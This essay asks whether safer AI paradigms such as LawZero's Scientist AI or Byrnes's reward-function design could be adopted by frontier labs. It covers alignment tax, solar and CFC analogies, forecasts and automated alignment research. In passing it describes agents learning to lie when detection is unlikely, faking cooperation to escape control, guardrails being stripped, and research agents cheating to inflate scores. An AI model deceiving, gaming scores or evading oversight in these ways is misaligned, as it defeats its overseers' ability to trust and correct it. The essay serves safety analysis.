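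Researchers also leave the frontier labs to start new companies, though not always to do safer work. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three former colleagues to automate scientific research, beginning with machine learning. Within about four months it had raised $1.2 billion, some of it from Google's parent company, without disclosing a product or business model. That is roughly five times everything LawZero has raised or been promised, so investors' willingness to fund a new approach doesn't show that they prefer safe ones. Inc. Russia reports Dean's claim that his agents had completed more than 5,000 cycles of improving models and infrastructure, which nobody outside the company has confirmed. It also notes that safety specialists fear such work could speed up AI development considerably.

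The remaining way for these companies to reach the mainstream is to be acquired. The chipmaker AMD reportedly plans to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. In May 2026 the software company SAP committed more than €1 billion to acquire Prior Labs, which builds models for data in tables. NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West*, an investor's essay, explains that SAP had its own AI team but that general language models don't handle tables well enough. Prior Labs became valuable by doing one job that language models do badly, and it displaced none of them. A guardrail company could be bought for the same reason. Its method would then reach far more users, but the buyer would decide where to set the threshold.

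## Would the labs adopt a safer method if one existed?

A company that buys a safety start-up mostly wants a better product. The labs will therefore adopt a safer way of building AI only if it is more capable or cheaper than existing methods, or if someone with power over frontier AI wants it for its safety. Some safety researchers doubt that either condition will be met.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to Demski's plan to develop a replacement that the labs could switch to. He thought it would be very hard to make a safer paradigm competitive enough, and he had other hopes that seemed more achievable. He thought powerful AI might come from a new paradigm rather than an extension of today's methods, but that safety researchers would struggle to steer the change towards something quite different and safer.

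Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another alignment researcher, generalized this doubt. He describes reformers facing a technology that harms the public but benefits everyone who uses it. Instead of reducing the harm, adding safeguards, or regulating or banning the technology, they try to invent a substitute that works on different principles and does the same job safely but slightly less competitively. He thinks this plan overestimates how much anyone can steer technology, and that people like it partly because it is pleasant to believe in. When a safer product does win, he usually credits the market. For example, plastic billiard balls helped save elephants because plastic was far cheaper than ivory.

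Gietelink Oldenziel criticizes a version of *differential technological development*, the idea that humanity should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that make it safer. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Demski's defenders answered with a list of products that governments had restricted, but Gietelink Oldenziel recommends such restrictions himself. He was asking for cases in which people deliberately developed a less competitive substitute and it replaced the original.

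### Solar power

Gietelink Oldenziel considered solar power the best candidate but still found it unconvincing. He estimated that it supplied about 2 per cent of the world's energy and said it had made little difference. A critic replied that renewables had reached about 40 per cent of energy production, then clarified that this applied only to the European Union. Gietelink Oldenziel pointed out that the figure was for electricity, which is only part of the energy people use.

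Both figures were roughly right. According to the energy think tank Ember, renewables generated 47 per cent of the EU's electricity in 2024. Solar generated about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. Most cars, furnaces and boilers still burn fuel directly, so solar's share of all energy was between 1 and 3 per cent. The higher figure allows for the heat that power stations waste when they burn fuel.

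The dispute was about whether a deliberately developed substitute can become competitive, and growth and price are better evidence on that than solar's share of all energy. That share is the better measure of whether solar has solved climate change, which it clearly hasn't. Solar output doubled in the three years to 2024. Gietelink Oldenziel also said that wind would probably never compete without large subsidies, but the International Renewable Energy Agency estimated that onshore wind was the cheapest source of new electricity in 2024. That estimate leaves out most of the cost of coping with calm days.

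Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did in the early 2020s, according to Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. Gietelink Oldenziel suspected that public policy had contributed little to this decline. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) broke down the decline between 1980 and 2012 by cause. It found that research, funded by governments and companies, was the most important cause, and that larger factories became almost as important after 2001. It concluded that policies to expand the market had played a key part, because sales paid for the factories and much of the private research.

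A breakdown like this can't show what would have happened without the subsidies, but it does show how they could have worked. The price of panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled:

$$P = P_0 \times 0.8^{\,n}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting price and $n$ is the number of doublings. Ten doublings cut the price by 89 per cent, but somebody has to buy the early panels while they are still a bad deal. Satellite builders did so from 1958, because they had few other ways to power a satellite. Governments paid for research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, mainly to secure their energy supply. From 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity for 20 years, and Chinese factories grew to meet the demand. Concern about the climate was only one of several motives.

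Solar is therefore a partial counterexample to Gietelink Oldenziel's argument. Governments helped make a very expensive technology cheap, though it took decades and buyers who didn't care about the climate also helped. A safer AI method would face a tougher competitor than solar did, because mainstream AI becomes more efficient every year, while coal power didn't get dramatically cheaper as solar was catching up.

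### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. By then, spray manufacturers could already switch to cheaper hydrocarbon gases, and the main barrier to switching was habit.

Refrigeration was different. Chemical companies had identified possible replacements for CFCs in the 1970s, but DuPont, the largest producer, largely stopped work on them around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Large-scale production of the main replacement for refrigerators began only around 1990, and by then governments had agreed to a complete phase-out.

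For refrigerators, candidate chemicals existed before the treaty, but the finished replacement came after it. DuPont had little reason to finish a more expensive gas while customers could buy the old one. Once the treaty guaranteed demand, the large producers had a reason to support stricter limits because they expected to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country gained less by refusing to join.

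This weakens Gietelink Oldenziel's contrast between regulating a harmful technology and developing a substitute, because with CFCs each made the other easier. It also suggests that outsiders may not need to bring their method to frontier quality before governments act, as long as experts agree that it can be finished. But the governments regulating CFCs had a measurable ozone hole and a deadline more than ten years away.

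The chemical that replaced CFCs in refrigerators did what chemists had been asked to do, which was to protect the ozone layer. But it also turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas, and governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to limit it. An AI method designed to prevent hidden goals could likewise succeed at that and leave other dangers untouched.

### Explosives

One of Demski's defenders offered explosives as an example of a technology that became safer without becoming less useful. Nitroglycerine was powerful but could explode when dropped. In 1867 Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, nitroglycerine soaked into a porous earth so that it would normally explode only when a detonator set it off. About a quarter of a typical early stick was inert earth, which made it weaker for its weight than pure nitroglycerine. Miners bought it anyway because they could carry it into a mine.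 They were also the people most likely to die in an accident, so they had their own reason to choose the safer explosive, even without a government requiring it.

When a safer explosive became available for American nuclear weapons, the military adopted it only where the extra weight mattered less. In 1966 and 1968, bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland, and the conventional explosive in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Weapon designers then turned to TATB, an explosive that is extremely hard to set off by accident but delivers about a third less energy for its weight than the one it replaced. The military accepted this loss in bombs carried by aircraft but not in the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles, because a heavier warhead would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

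Explosives also differ from AI because chemists could learn from an accident and try again, whereas a sufficiently bad failure of advanced AI might leave nobody able to do so. The defender of the comparison acknowledged this difference.

### Putting a size on the alignment tax

The alignment tax ranges from nothing to a case where no amount of money or time will make the safe system as capable as the unsafe one. Between these extremes, it helps to convert extra compute into lost time. The widely used estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 works out at about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace continues, a method that needs $m$ times the compute sets a developer back by roughly

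$$\frac{\ln m}{\ln 2.5}\ \text{years}$$

A 10 per cent tax then delays a lab by about five weeks, a doubling of compute by about nine months, and a tenfold increase by two and a half years. These estimates are rough, since a lab could also spend more to catch up. By Amodei's account, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab could stay in the race after a delay of a few weeks but would usually lose its place after one of nine months.

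### If safety costs nothing extra

If a safer method were no more expensive and no less capable, the labs could switch to it for purely commercial reasons. Bengio thinks Scientist AI could be such a method. In 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he says it needn't cost more and might reason better, because a system that learns cause and effect should cope better with unfamiliar situations.

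Rob Wiblin asked Bengio in an interview why the labs weren't already investing in his method. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the labs were so busy competing that they focused entirely on small improvements to their current methods. So even if a safer method added nothing to running costs, a lab would still have to reassign staff, change its code and divert attention from its current work to adopt it.

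Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might be more willing to gamble. Suppose a leading lab has an 80 per cent chance of staying ahead, and moving a fifth of its staff to a new method would cut this to 65 per cent unless the method works. If the method has a one in ten chance of working and would then guarantee first place, the gamble lowers the leader's overall chance to 68.5 per cent, so it should refuse. A straggler whose chance would fall from 5 to 4 per cent if the method failed should accept, because the gamble raises its overall chance to 13.6 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real difference in incentives. Bengio found the idea plausible, though neither he nor Wiblin named a company that might try it. No frontier lab appears to have announced that it will train a flagship model with the new method.

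A more pessimistic view is that labs choose among safety ideas partly by convenience and their leaders' taste. Researchers can easily generate alignment ideas, and from outside most look about equally promising, but supporting one in a product may take a whole team and make the model slower. On this view, a lab would abandon a method in which it has invested heavily only for one that was clearly more capable or efficient. This seems too strong for components, since labs have added safety methods of their own that didn't replace anything, but it is more convincing for whole paradigms.

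A small experiment also can't establish that a method has no tax at frontier scale. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. Suppose the mainstream method's reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.05}$ and the safer method's as $C^{-0.048}$, and the two do equally well in the small test. At a million times the compute of that test, the safer method would need 78 per cent more compute to match the mainstream method. By the conversion above, that is a delay of about seven and a half months. LawZero would need to compare models of several sizes to detect the difference.

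Markets also reward only the safety that buyers can see. The blog Cold Takes disagrees with people who celebrated because AI companies had to make their models behave better to have a viable product. If training teaches a model only to look safe to its testers, customers may be satisfied while the danger remains. A method whose main advantage is the absence of hidden goals would therefore have trouble winning customers on that point alone.

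### When the tax is a few weeks

A lab can absorb a small tax but needs a reason to accept it. Reflection AI's rule for accepting changes to its pretraining recipe would exclude a method with a 10 per cent tax, but labs sometimes accept more. Anthropic reported in 2025 that classifiers meant to stop people from extracting dangerous weapons knowledge added 23.7 per cent to the compute for running its model, and it put classifiers of this kind into its products. These were a safeguard around an existing model, and Anthropic could adjust or remove them. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to put off pretraining for at least six weeks, which by the same rough conversion is equivalent to about a 10 per cent tax on compute.

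Customers who bear the losses themselves could give the labs a reason to adopt a safer method, as miners did with dynamite. A business that lets an AI agent into its systems has a direct interest in preventing the agent from deleting its data. Vercel's switch to Jev shows that such a customer will install an outsider's guardrail, but Jev was also faster, so Vercel didn't have to sacrifice performance for safety. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people.

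Insurers could charge AI labs for some of the harm their systems might cause. Bengio (2025) proposed liability insurance for AI developers as a market incentive for safety, and urged governments to make it compulsory, as it is for nuclear power. Suppose a safer method adds $100 million to the cost of a $1 billion training run but cuts the chance of a $10 billion claim from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Expected claims would fall by $150 million. An insurer that could measure the difference would charge the safer lab less, and the lab would save money by switching.

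But insurers have almost no record of AI disasters to base prices on. In late 2025 several, including WR Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Insurance also works badly for the largest risks. American nuclear operators share a pool of roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for any damage above that. Insurance could not pay for a catastrophe that bankrupted the insurer, and it would be useless if nobody survived to make a claim.

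### When the tax is months or years

If adopting a safer method would make a lab fall behind its competitors, only governments can get the whole industry to adopt it. They could require the method or something equally safe, much as they forced industry to replace CFCs, or subsidize it until it became cheaper, as they did with solar power.

Governments have so far done more to fund research into safer methods than to create demand for them. Canada and Germany are backing LawZero, and the UK is funding ARIA's programme. No government appears to have promised to buy AI built by a safer method at a higher price, which would be the closest equivalent to Germany's support for solar. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but neither law requires a particular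 training method.

A requirement in one country could also push development to others. Bengio wants a coalition, starting with democracies, whose members would agree to develop advanced AI safely and share its benefits. He thinks countries such as Canada and the UK might overtake the leading labs by specialising in safety. They could do so only if the tax were small or customers valued safety highly. A coalition that accepted a large tax would need something like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and a way to check what happens inside other countries' data centres. Bengio wants governments to fund research on such checks, which suggests they are not ready.

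Greenblatt's doubt is strongest if the tax is large, because an outside method then depends on the same political action that could regulate the mainstream directly. The method could still make that action easier, since officials can more easily ban a product when voters have an alternative.

### When the safeguards come off

If a safer method also learns more efficiently or predicts better, labs and governments will want it for its ability, and they may leave out the parts that made it safe. The outside researchers who developed it would then have sped up the development they were trying to make safe.

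Scientist AI is a good test of this worry because its inventors discuss it openly. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent. In the full interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin raises an old criticism, that anyone could turn such a system into an agent by asking it which action would achieve a goal. Bengio agrees that this can be done, and plans to do it himself. In symbols, the agent would choose

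$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ Q\big(G \text{ and } S \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(a)\big)$$

where $x$ is the situation, $a$ is a possible action, $G$ means that the user's goal is achieved and $S$ means that a safety condition holds. Someone who wanted an agent without the safety condition could delete $S$ and leave the Predictor unchanged.

Even with $S$ in place, the search creates a new risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original Scientist AI paper, warns that asking for plans of action could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, because picking the most promising plan resembles maximising a reward. If the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, it has a 63 per cent chance of approving at least one in a search through 10,000 independent harmful plans.

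Bengio proposes two safeguards. The Predictor would give a confidence level for each of its estimates, and the system would reject plans it couldn't evaluate reliably. The same model would also serve as both agent and guardrail, to avoid training a separate, more capable agent that learns to get around a weaker guardrail. He believes he can extend the mathematical guarantees to such an agent. In July, LawZero still described agents as an area of current research, beyond what its paper had established.

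None of this helps against an owner who wants a dangerous system. Bengio says such a person could "just remove the guardrail" or tell the AI to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to seize lasting power than people are to lose control of AI by accident, partly because he thinks he has found a way to prevent the accident. If he is right, a reliable and obedient predictor might be especially useful to a would-be dictator, who would also want an AI without goals of its own.

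### Secrecy, licences and safety that can't be removed

The simplest protection is not to publish. Conjecture withheld most of its technical details, and Kosoy declines to discuss rough implementations. This makes sense for a group that hopes to overtake the labs, but it blocks most of the other routes, because nobody else can check, install or require a method they haven't seen. Secrecy also protects an idea only until someone else has it, and any competitor who saw a finished system work would know that such a method was possible.

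LawZero has chosen to publish its theory but be more careful about sharing later work. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that LawZero's board would help decide who to work with and how to share the work, so that it doesn't become "a tool of domination". Such an organisation could publish its safety argument and test results but keep its trained model on its own computers. It could license access to customers on condition that they use the guardrail, and withdraw access if they broke the terms. This would protect the model fairly well but would do much less to protect the method, which a rich lab could rebuild from the published papers.

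A government licensing system would also apply to that lab. Developers would need permission to train or release a powerful model, and the regulator could refuse any version without adequate safeguards. American courts might limit such a system. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, so a rule about releasing trained models would be easier to defend than one that restricted publishing a training method. Inspectors would also have to check that the safeguards were still running after approval, since changing a few lines of code could switch them off.

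The most attractive protection is a design in which removing the safety also removes the ability. Bengio and colleagues claim something close to this when they say that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also make coordinated deception difficult. This is plausible for two parts of the design, separating claims from facts and training towards the Bayesian posterior. Both should make answers more accurate as well as more honest, so a lab that dropped either would get a worse predictor.

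The guardrail is different, because the Predictor is just as accurate without it. The rule against rewarding the Predictor for the consequences of its answers is different too. A lab could train a Predictor exactly as LawZero recommends, then reward it for finishing long tasks, as the lab does with its current models. The Predictor would probably lose some calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 model's confidence closely matched how often it was right on a standard test, and that later training made the match much worse. OpenAI released the less calibrated version anyway, because the later training made it a more useful assistant.

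It is therefore hard to remove Scientist AI's safety without weakening its ability to predict, but easy to remove it and keep the ability to act, and customers increasingly pay for AI that can act. Adoption thus depends more on Bengio's unfinished agent than on the Predictor. If an agent built under his rules could match one trained by reward, a lab would gain little by breaking those rules.

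## Is there enough time for an alternative to matter?

Bengio has not yet built that agent, and most other outside projects are further from completion. The frontier labs may create AI that can do most research, probably with their current method. If that happens within two or three years, an alternative will matter only if it needs little more work or if AI systems can finish it.

### What the forecasts leave open

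Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Those of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are among the shortest. Its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, gave outsiders about two years. In April 2026 the group estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that pace, the length would grow at least a hundredfold in two and a half years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

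In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave much later dates. The median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The survey set a high standard, since the AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

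If the date is around 2028, outsiders have time to supply a guardrail, show regulators a small demonstration, or write down ideas for AI systems to develop. A full replacement for the labs' models would almost certainly be too late, since LawZero has not yet published results from even a small one. If the date is in the early 2030s, LawZero could train models of several sizes, measure its alignment tax, and perhaps get close to frontier quality if a government paid for the compute. Only a date like 2050 gives Kosoy's group decades to finish a theory of agents and then build something with it. Governments would also need decades to make an expensive method cheap, as they did with solar panels.

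### How long until the next paradigm?

Scott Alexander wrote *New Paradigms Won't Save You* to answer people who think AI needs a new paradigm and conclude that dangerous AI must be far off. He estimates the wait for a new advance from the time since the last comparable one. The Transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so he expects something equally important in about nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and expects an advance that big in 16 years.

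Alexander calls this rule *Lindy's law*. In another essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends it as the default when people know nothing about the process they are predicting. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive just at the end of a very long cycle. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

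To turn this into a formula, suppose that someone checks at a random moment between two advances. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If $T$ years have passed, the remaining wait is longer than $t$ years only when that share is below $T/(T+t)$. So

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

For the second geyser, the chance of an eruption within the hour is $1 - 10/70$, or about 86 per cent. For AI, the answer depends on which past advance counts as comparable:

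| Last comparable advance | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written-out reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |

Alexander uses the two lower rows. He says that even if AI needs an advance as big as deep learning, people should give that advance a 25 per cent chance of arriving within about five years. Many people who think language models will be enough also expect powerful AI to take about five years.

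### How much the rule can support

Alexander's list contains only three completed gaps between advances of this size, lasting roughly 15, 43 and 7 years. Someone using the rule in 1968, a year after the first networks with several layers, would have given even odds of another advance within a year, but the next one took 42 years. Someone using it in 2009 would have put the median at 2051, but deep learning arrived in 2010. The rule is meant to hold only on average over random moments, so these misses don't refute it, but three gaps are too few to confirm it.

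The present may also not be a random moment. People are asking about the next paradigm because the field is moving fast and has more researchers than ever. Alexander thinks that this growth, and help from AI itself, will bring the next advance sooner than the rule predicts, so he calls the rule a useful upper bound. That is too strong, because with $T = 9$ the formula gives a one in ten chance of waiting more than 81 years, and the average wait is infinite. Sometimes the next advance never comes. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster.

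Researchers also tend to recognise an advance only afterwards, as they did with the method behind AlexNet. If LeCun's architecture turns out to replace the language model, historians will date the new paradigm to before Alexander calculated how long it would take to arrive.

AI may also need more than one such advance. If advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the same reasoning gives a chance of $\left(t/(T+t)\right)^2$ that two arrive within $t$ years. With $T = 9$, it takes three years to reach a 25 per cent chance of one advance and nine years to reach the same chance of two.

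The rule is enough to show, as Alexander intends, that "we need a new paradigm" is a poor reason to relax. It is less useful to safety researchers for planning, because it covers advances by anyone. Most people looking for a new paradigm are not trying to make AI safer, so the chance that a safety group finds one within three years is well below 25 per cent.

### What happens once somebody finds it

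ChatGPT appeared five years after the Transformer. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which the labs have now done. If somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier lab willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

This probably makes the change sound too easy. On Alexander's own list, training on human feedback dates from 2022, so researchers were still inventing new methods for part of those five years. A new method might also need different data, or run badly on the labs' chips, as capsule networks did. But the labs would start with far more compute than OpenAI had in 2017.

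If Alexander is even roughly right, a new paradigm could displace the mainstream one without displacing the labs. A lab would soon scale up any method that a small group published, and a group that kept its method secret would have to pay for a frontier training run itself. The main reason to think a small group could still displace the labs is Byrnes's claim that a small team could build such AI with very little compute.

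Outsiders who want a lab to adopt their method have a better chance, but they can't choose the timing if Alexander is right that labs will consider new proposals only when scaling stalls. He dates the scaling trend to about 2019, so by his rule it has a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting more than seven. A safety group would need to keep working code and results at several sizes ready until the trend ends. It would also compete with every other available proposal, and a lab whose progress had just stopped would probably care most about which one restarted progress.

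### Designing the reward before the agent exists

Byrnes wants safety researchers to prepare for the next paradigm without helping to create it. He expects that paradigm to be a new kind of reinforcement learning agent that learns mainly by pursuing reward rather than by imitating text. He argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that almost nobody is working on what such an agent should be rewarded for.

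The *reward function* is the part of the program that defines which outcomes count as good. It is usually very short, but it largely determines what the agent learns to do. AlphaZero, for example, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If its programmers swapped the two numbers, the same training would teach it to lose with superhuman skill.

Byrnes illustrates why a good reward function is hard to write by comparing a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. In practice the two are the same, because the program can penalise only the lies it detects. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for a lie and loses 10 if the lie is detected. If the chance of detection is $d$, the average reward for a lie is $1 - 10d$. Training then encourages lies with less than a 10 per cent chance of detection and discourages those that are easier to catch.

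In *Reward Function Design*, a guide to his working concepts, Byrnes calls such rewards *behaviorist* because they depend only on what an outside observer can see. He believes they will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. In humans, the brain's social rewards seem to depend partly on what a person is thinking, since people feel pride just from imagining how a friend would see them. A similar reward function for an AI would have to read the agent's thoughts well enough to reward the right ones.

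In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes describes how this work could reach a real system. Developers of the new kind of agent will have a slot in their code labelled "reward function". At first they will try obvious rewards, switch the agent off when it misbehaves, and try again. That will eventually stop being safe. If they notice in time, they may search the literature for something better, and Byrnes wants them to find good ideas there. This plan doesn't require a frontier lab's compute or a small group to beat the labs, but the developers have to notice the danger before their agent can resist being switched off.

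Byrnes admits he doesn't yet have the answer. One plan is to give the agent particular desires directly, such as wanting to obey the law, but he worries that these desires would change as the agent kept learning and met new situations. The other is to copy human social instincts, but he fears that these instincts make people decent only at human speed and in a society where others can push back. He says both plans have "severe issues" that might not be solvable. For 2026, he planned to work towards reward functions and training environments in pseudocode, or towards a proof that no solution exists.

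One reply to Byrnes's appeal for a new field was that language models need it too, since their developers are also relying more on rewards. Byrnes agrees that his argument about behaviorist rewards would apply to future language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning. His work could therefore be useful even if no successor to language models arrives, so the case for supporting it is stronger than his forecast alone would suggest.

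### How much language-model research would carry over

Some researchers who study language models think their work would still help if the first AI capable of taking over were not a language model. Tests of behaviour should transfer most easily, because a test for dangerous abilities or deception needs only a system that can attempt the task. Researchers could run many existing tests unchanged on a new kind of AI. They could also repeat experiments in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another team tries to find it. Interpretability tools that break a network's activity into parts, only a few of which are active at once, might also transfer, because any general system needs only a little of its knowledge for a given task.

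Researchers could not read a system's reasoning if it didn't write any. More seriously, the new system might generalise differently. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about a system that had never learned from human text. Researchers could still run the test, but they would have to work out again what the results meant.

A critic of this optimism describes how the mistake could happen. A developer correctly concludes that current language models don't secretly plot, but later removes one of their limitations with a small design change that also removes the reason they were safe. Because the change seems minor, nobody repeats the safety work.

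Language models could also help indirectly if they were trustworthy, by monitoring the new agents and doing much of the research on aligning them. Byrnes doubts that this would happen by default. People could do that research today, yet he guesses that perhaps a thousand times more money and effort goes into making reinforcement learning agents powerful than into making them safe. The same companies would presumably direct their language models according to the same priorities. His objection is about what companies would choose to do, so a lab or government that set aside AI labour for safety would largely answer it.

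### Can AI researchers finish an incomplete theory?

Nesov's case for leaving ideas to AI researchers depends on using their labour well. Defenders of the plan answered Demski's objection by pointing out that even a method ready in principle would need an enormous amount of theory and software to replace a frontier model. With only two years left, AI would have to do much of that work in either case. On this view, Demski's nearly finished method and Nesov's partial theory differ in how much AI has to add.

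Defenders also argue that AI will learn to open new research areas later than it learns most other tasks, because few tasks take longer. While AI can carry out projects but can't choose them well, an agenda written by human researchers could be especially valuable.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to fix ten known problems, including flattery, deception and reward hacking, in small open models that showed them. For each problem, a group of agents surveyed the literature. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then received a score, shared its findings with the other four, and tried again.

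The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five tests:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

Chen and colleagues combined these figures with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and 2 per cent on a third would score 17 per cent, compared with 34 per cent under an ordinary average. The agents never saw the test questions. Another AI checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

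For all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents didn't know about. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one problem. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it.

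In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it found training data that brought the early version to 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. So a weaker model did much of the measurable work of aligning a stronger one, although its work was scored on the same kind of audit it had optimised for.

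### Do human ideas still help?

Chen and colleagues also tested something close to Nesov's plan. In 30 runs the agents started from a human researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. This is evidence against the claim that AI agents need people to choose their research direction, at least on problems where they can try an idea and see a score within the hour.

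Human research may still have helped, because both groups had read the same survey of published work. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a test on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. They ran each condition only once, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it supports writing unusual ideas down, even if nobody tells the AI to start with them.

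Left alone, however, the agents mostly followed the dominant literature. Versions of one technique made up 98 per cent of their methods on flattery and 95 per cent on power-seeking. An AI researcher with the same habits would be unlikely to take up infra-Bayesianism on its own. Chen and colleagues were able to get more novel methods by having an AI judge reject familiar proposals. In a broader audit of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. The part of Nesov's argument that holds up best is therefore that people may still have to ask for an unpopular approach.

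### Research without a score

The agents improved quickly because every attempt received a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much of alignment research can't be scored this way. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One is deciding what an experiment on today's model implies about a much more powerful one. Another is combining many results that share assumptions and so might all be wrong for the same reason.

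Bowkis and colleagues think AI could make these errors harder to find, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. With a very powerful AI system, researchers might not discover the error until the system is released.

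Only some of the work in foundational theory can be checked automatically. A computer can check a proof, so AI systems might soon extend Kosoy's theorems to larger problems. But no test measures whether infra-Bayesianism defines an agent in the right way, or whether a proved property is the one that would keep people safe. An AI could complete the theory correctly from bad definitions, and the finished theorems would make the mistake look more convincing. Kosoy and a few colleagues might be able to spot the mistake, but they would have to read far more than they could ever have written.

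Even on measurable tasks, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The cheating was relatively easy to catch because the rules were explicit and the agents weren't trying hard to hide it. It would be harder to catch in theoretical work, where a theorist could quietly choose a convenient definition without breaking any rule.

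Speed is another problem. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked independently for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. They expect alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Automated research may therefore help the mainstream before it helps any alternative, because the tests, code and literature that these agents need already exist for language models.

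Outsiders could reduce that disadvantage by turning parts of their agendas into problems with checkable answers. Byrnes could specify small environments where an agent could get away with cheating but a good reward function should prevent it. LawZero could have agents search for inputs that make its Predictor underestimate harm. Even a small non-profit could afford this work. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one agent at about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of chips for training.

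## How can a bet that will probably fail be justified?

Cheap AI agents make experiments less expensive, but a researcher who works on an unusual method still gives up years that could go into something else. Most of the evidence suggests that any particular method will fail. The years may still be well spent, because a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth more than a good chance of a small one. To judge this, the researcher has to roughly estimate the chance of success and compare the bet with what the same years would achieve elsewhere.

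### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a group wants its method to replace the mainstream one. The method has to become competitive with the labs' models, and it has to do so in time. Labs or governments then have to adopt it, and its safety has to survive in the version they use. As an illustration, take the chances of these steps to be 5, 30, 30 and 50 per cent, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that all four succeed is

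$$0.05 \times 0.30 \times 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.00225$$

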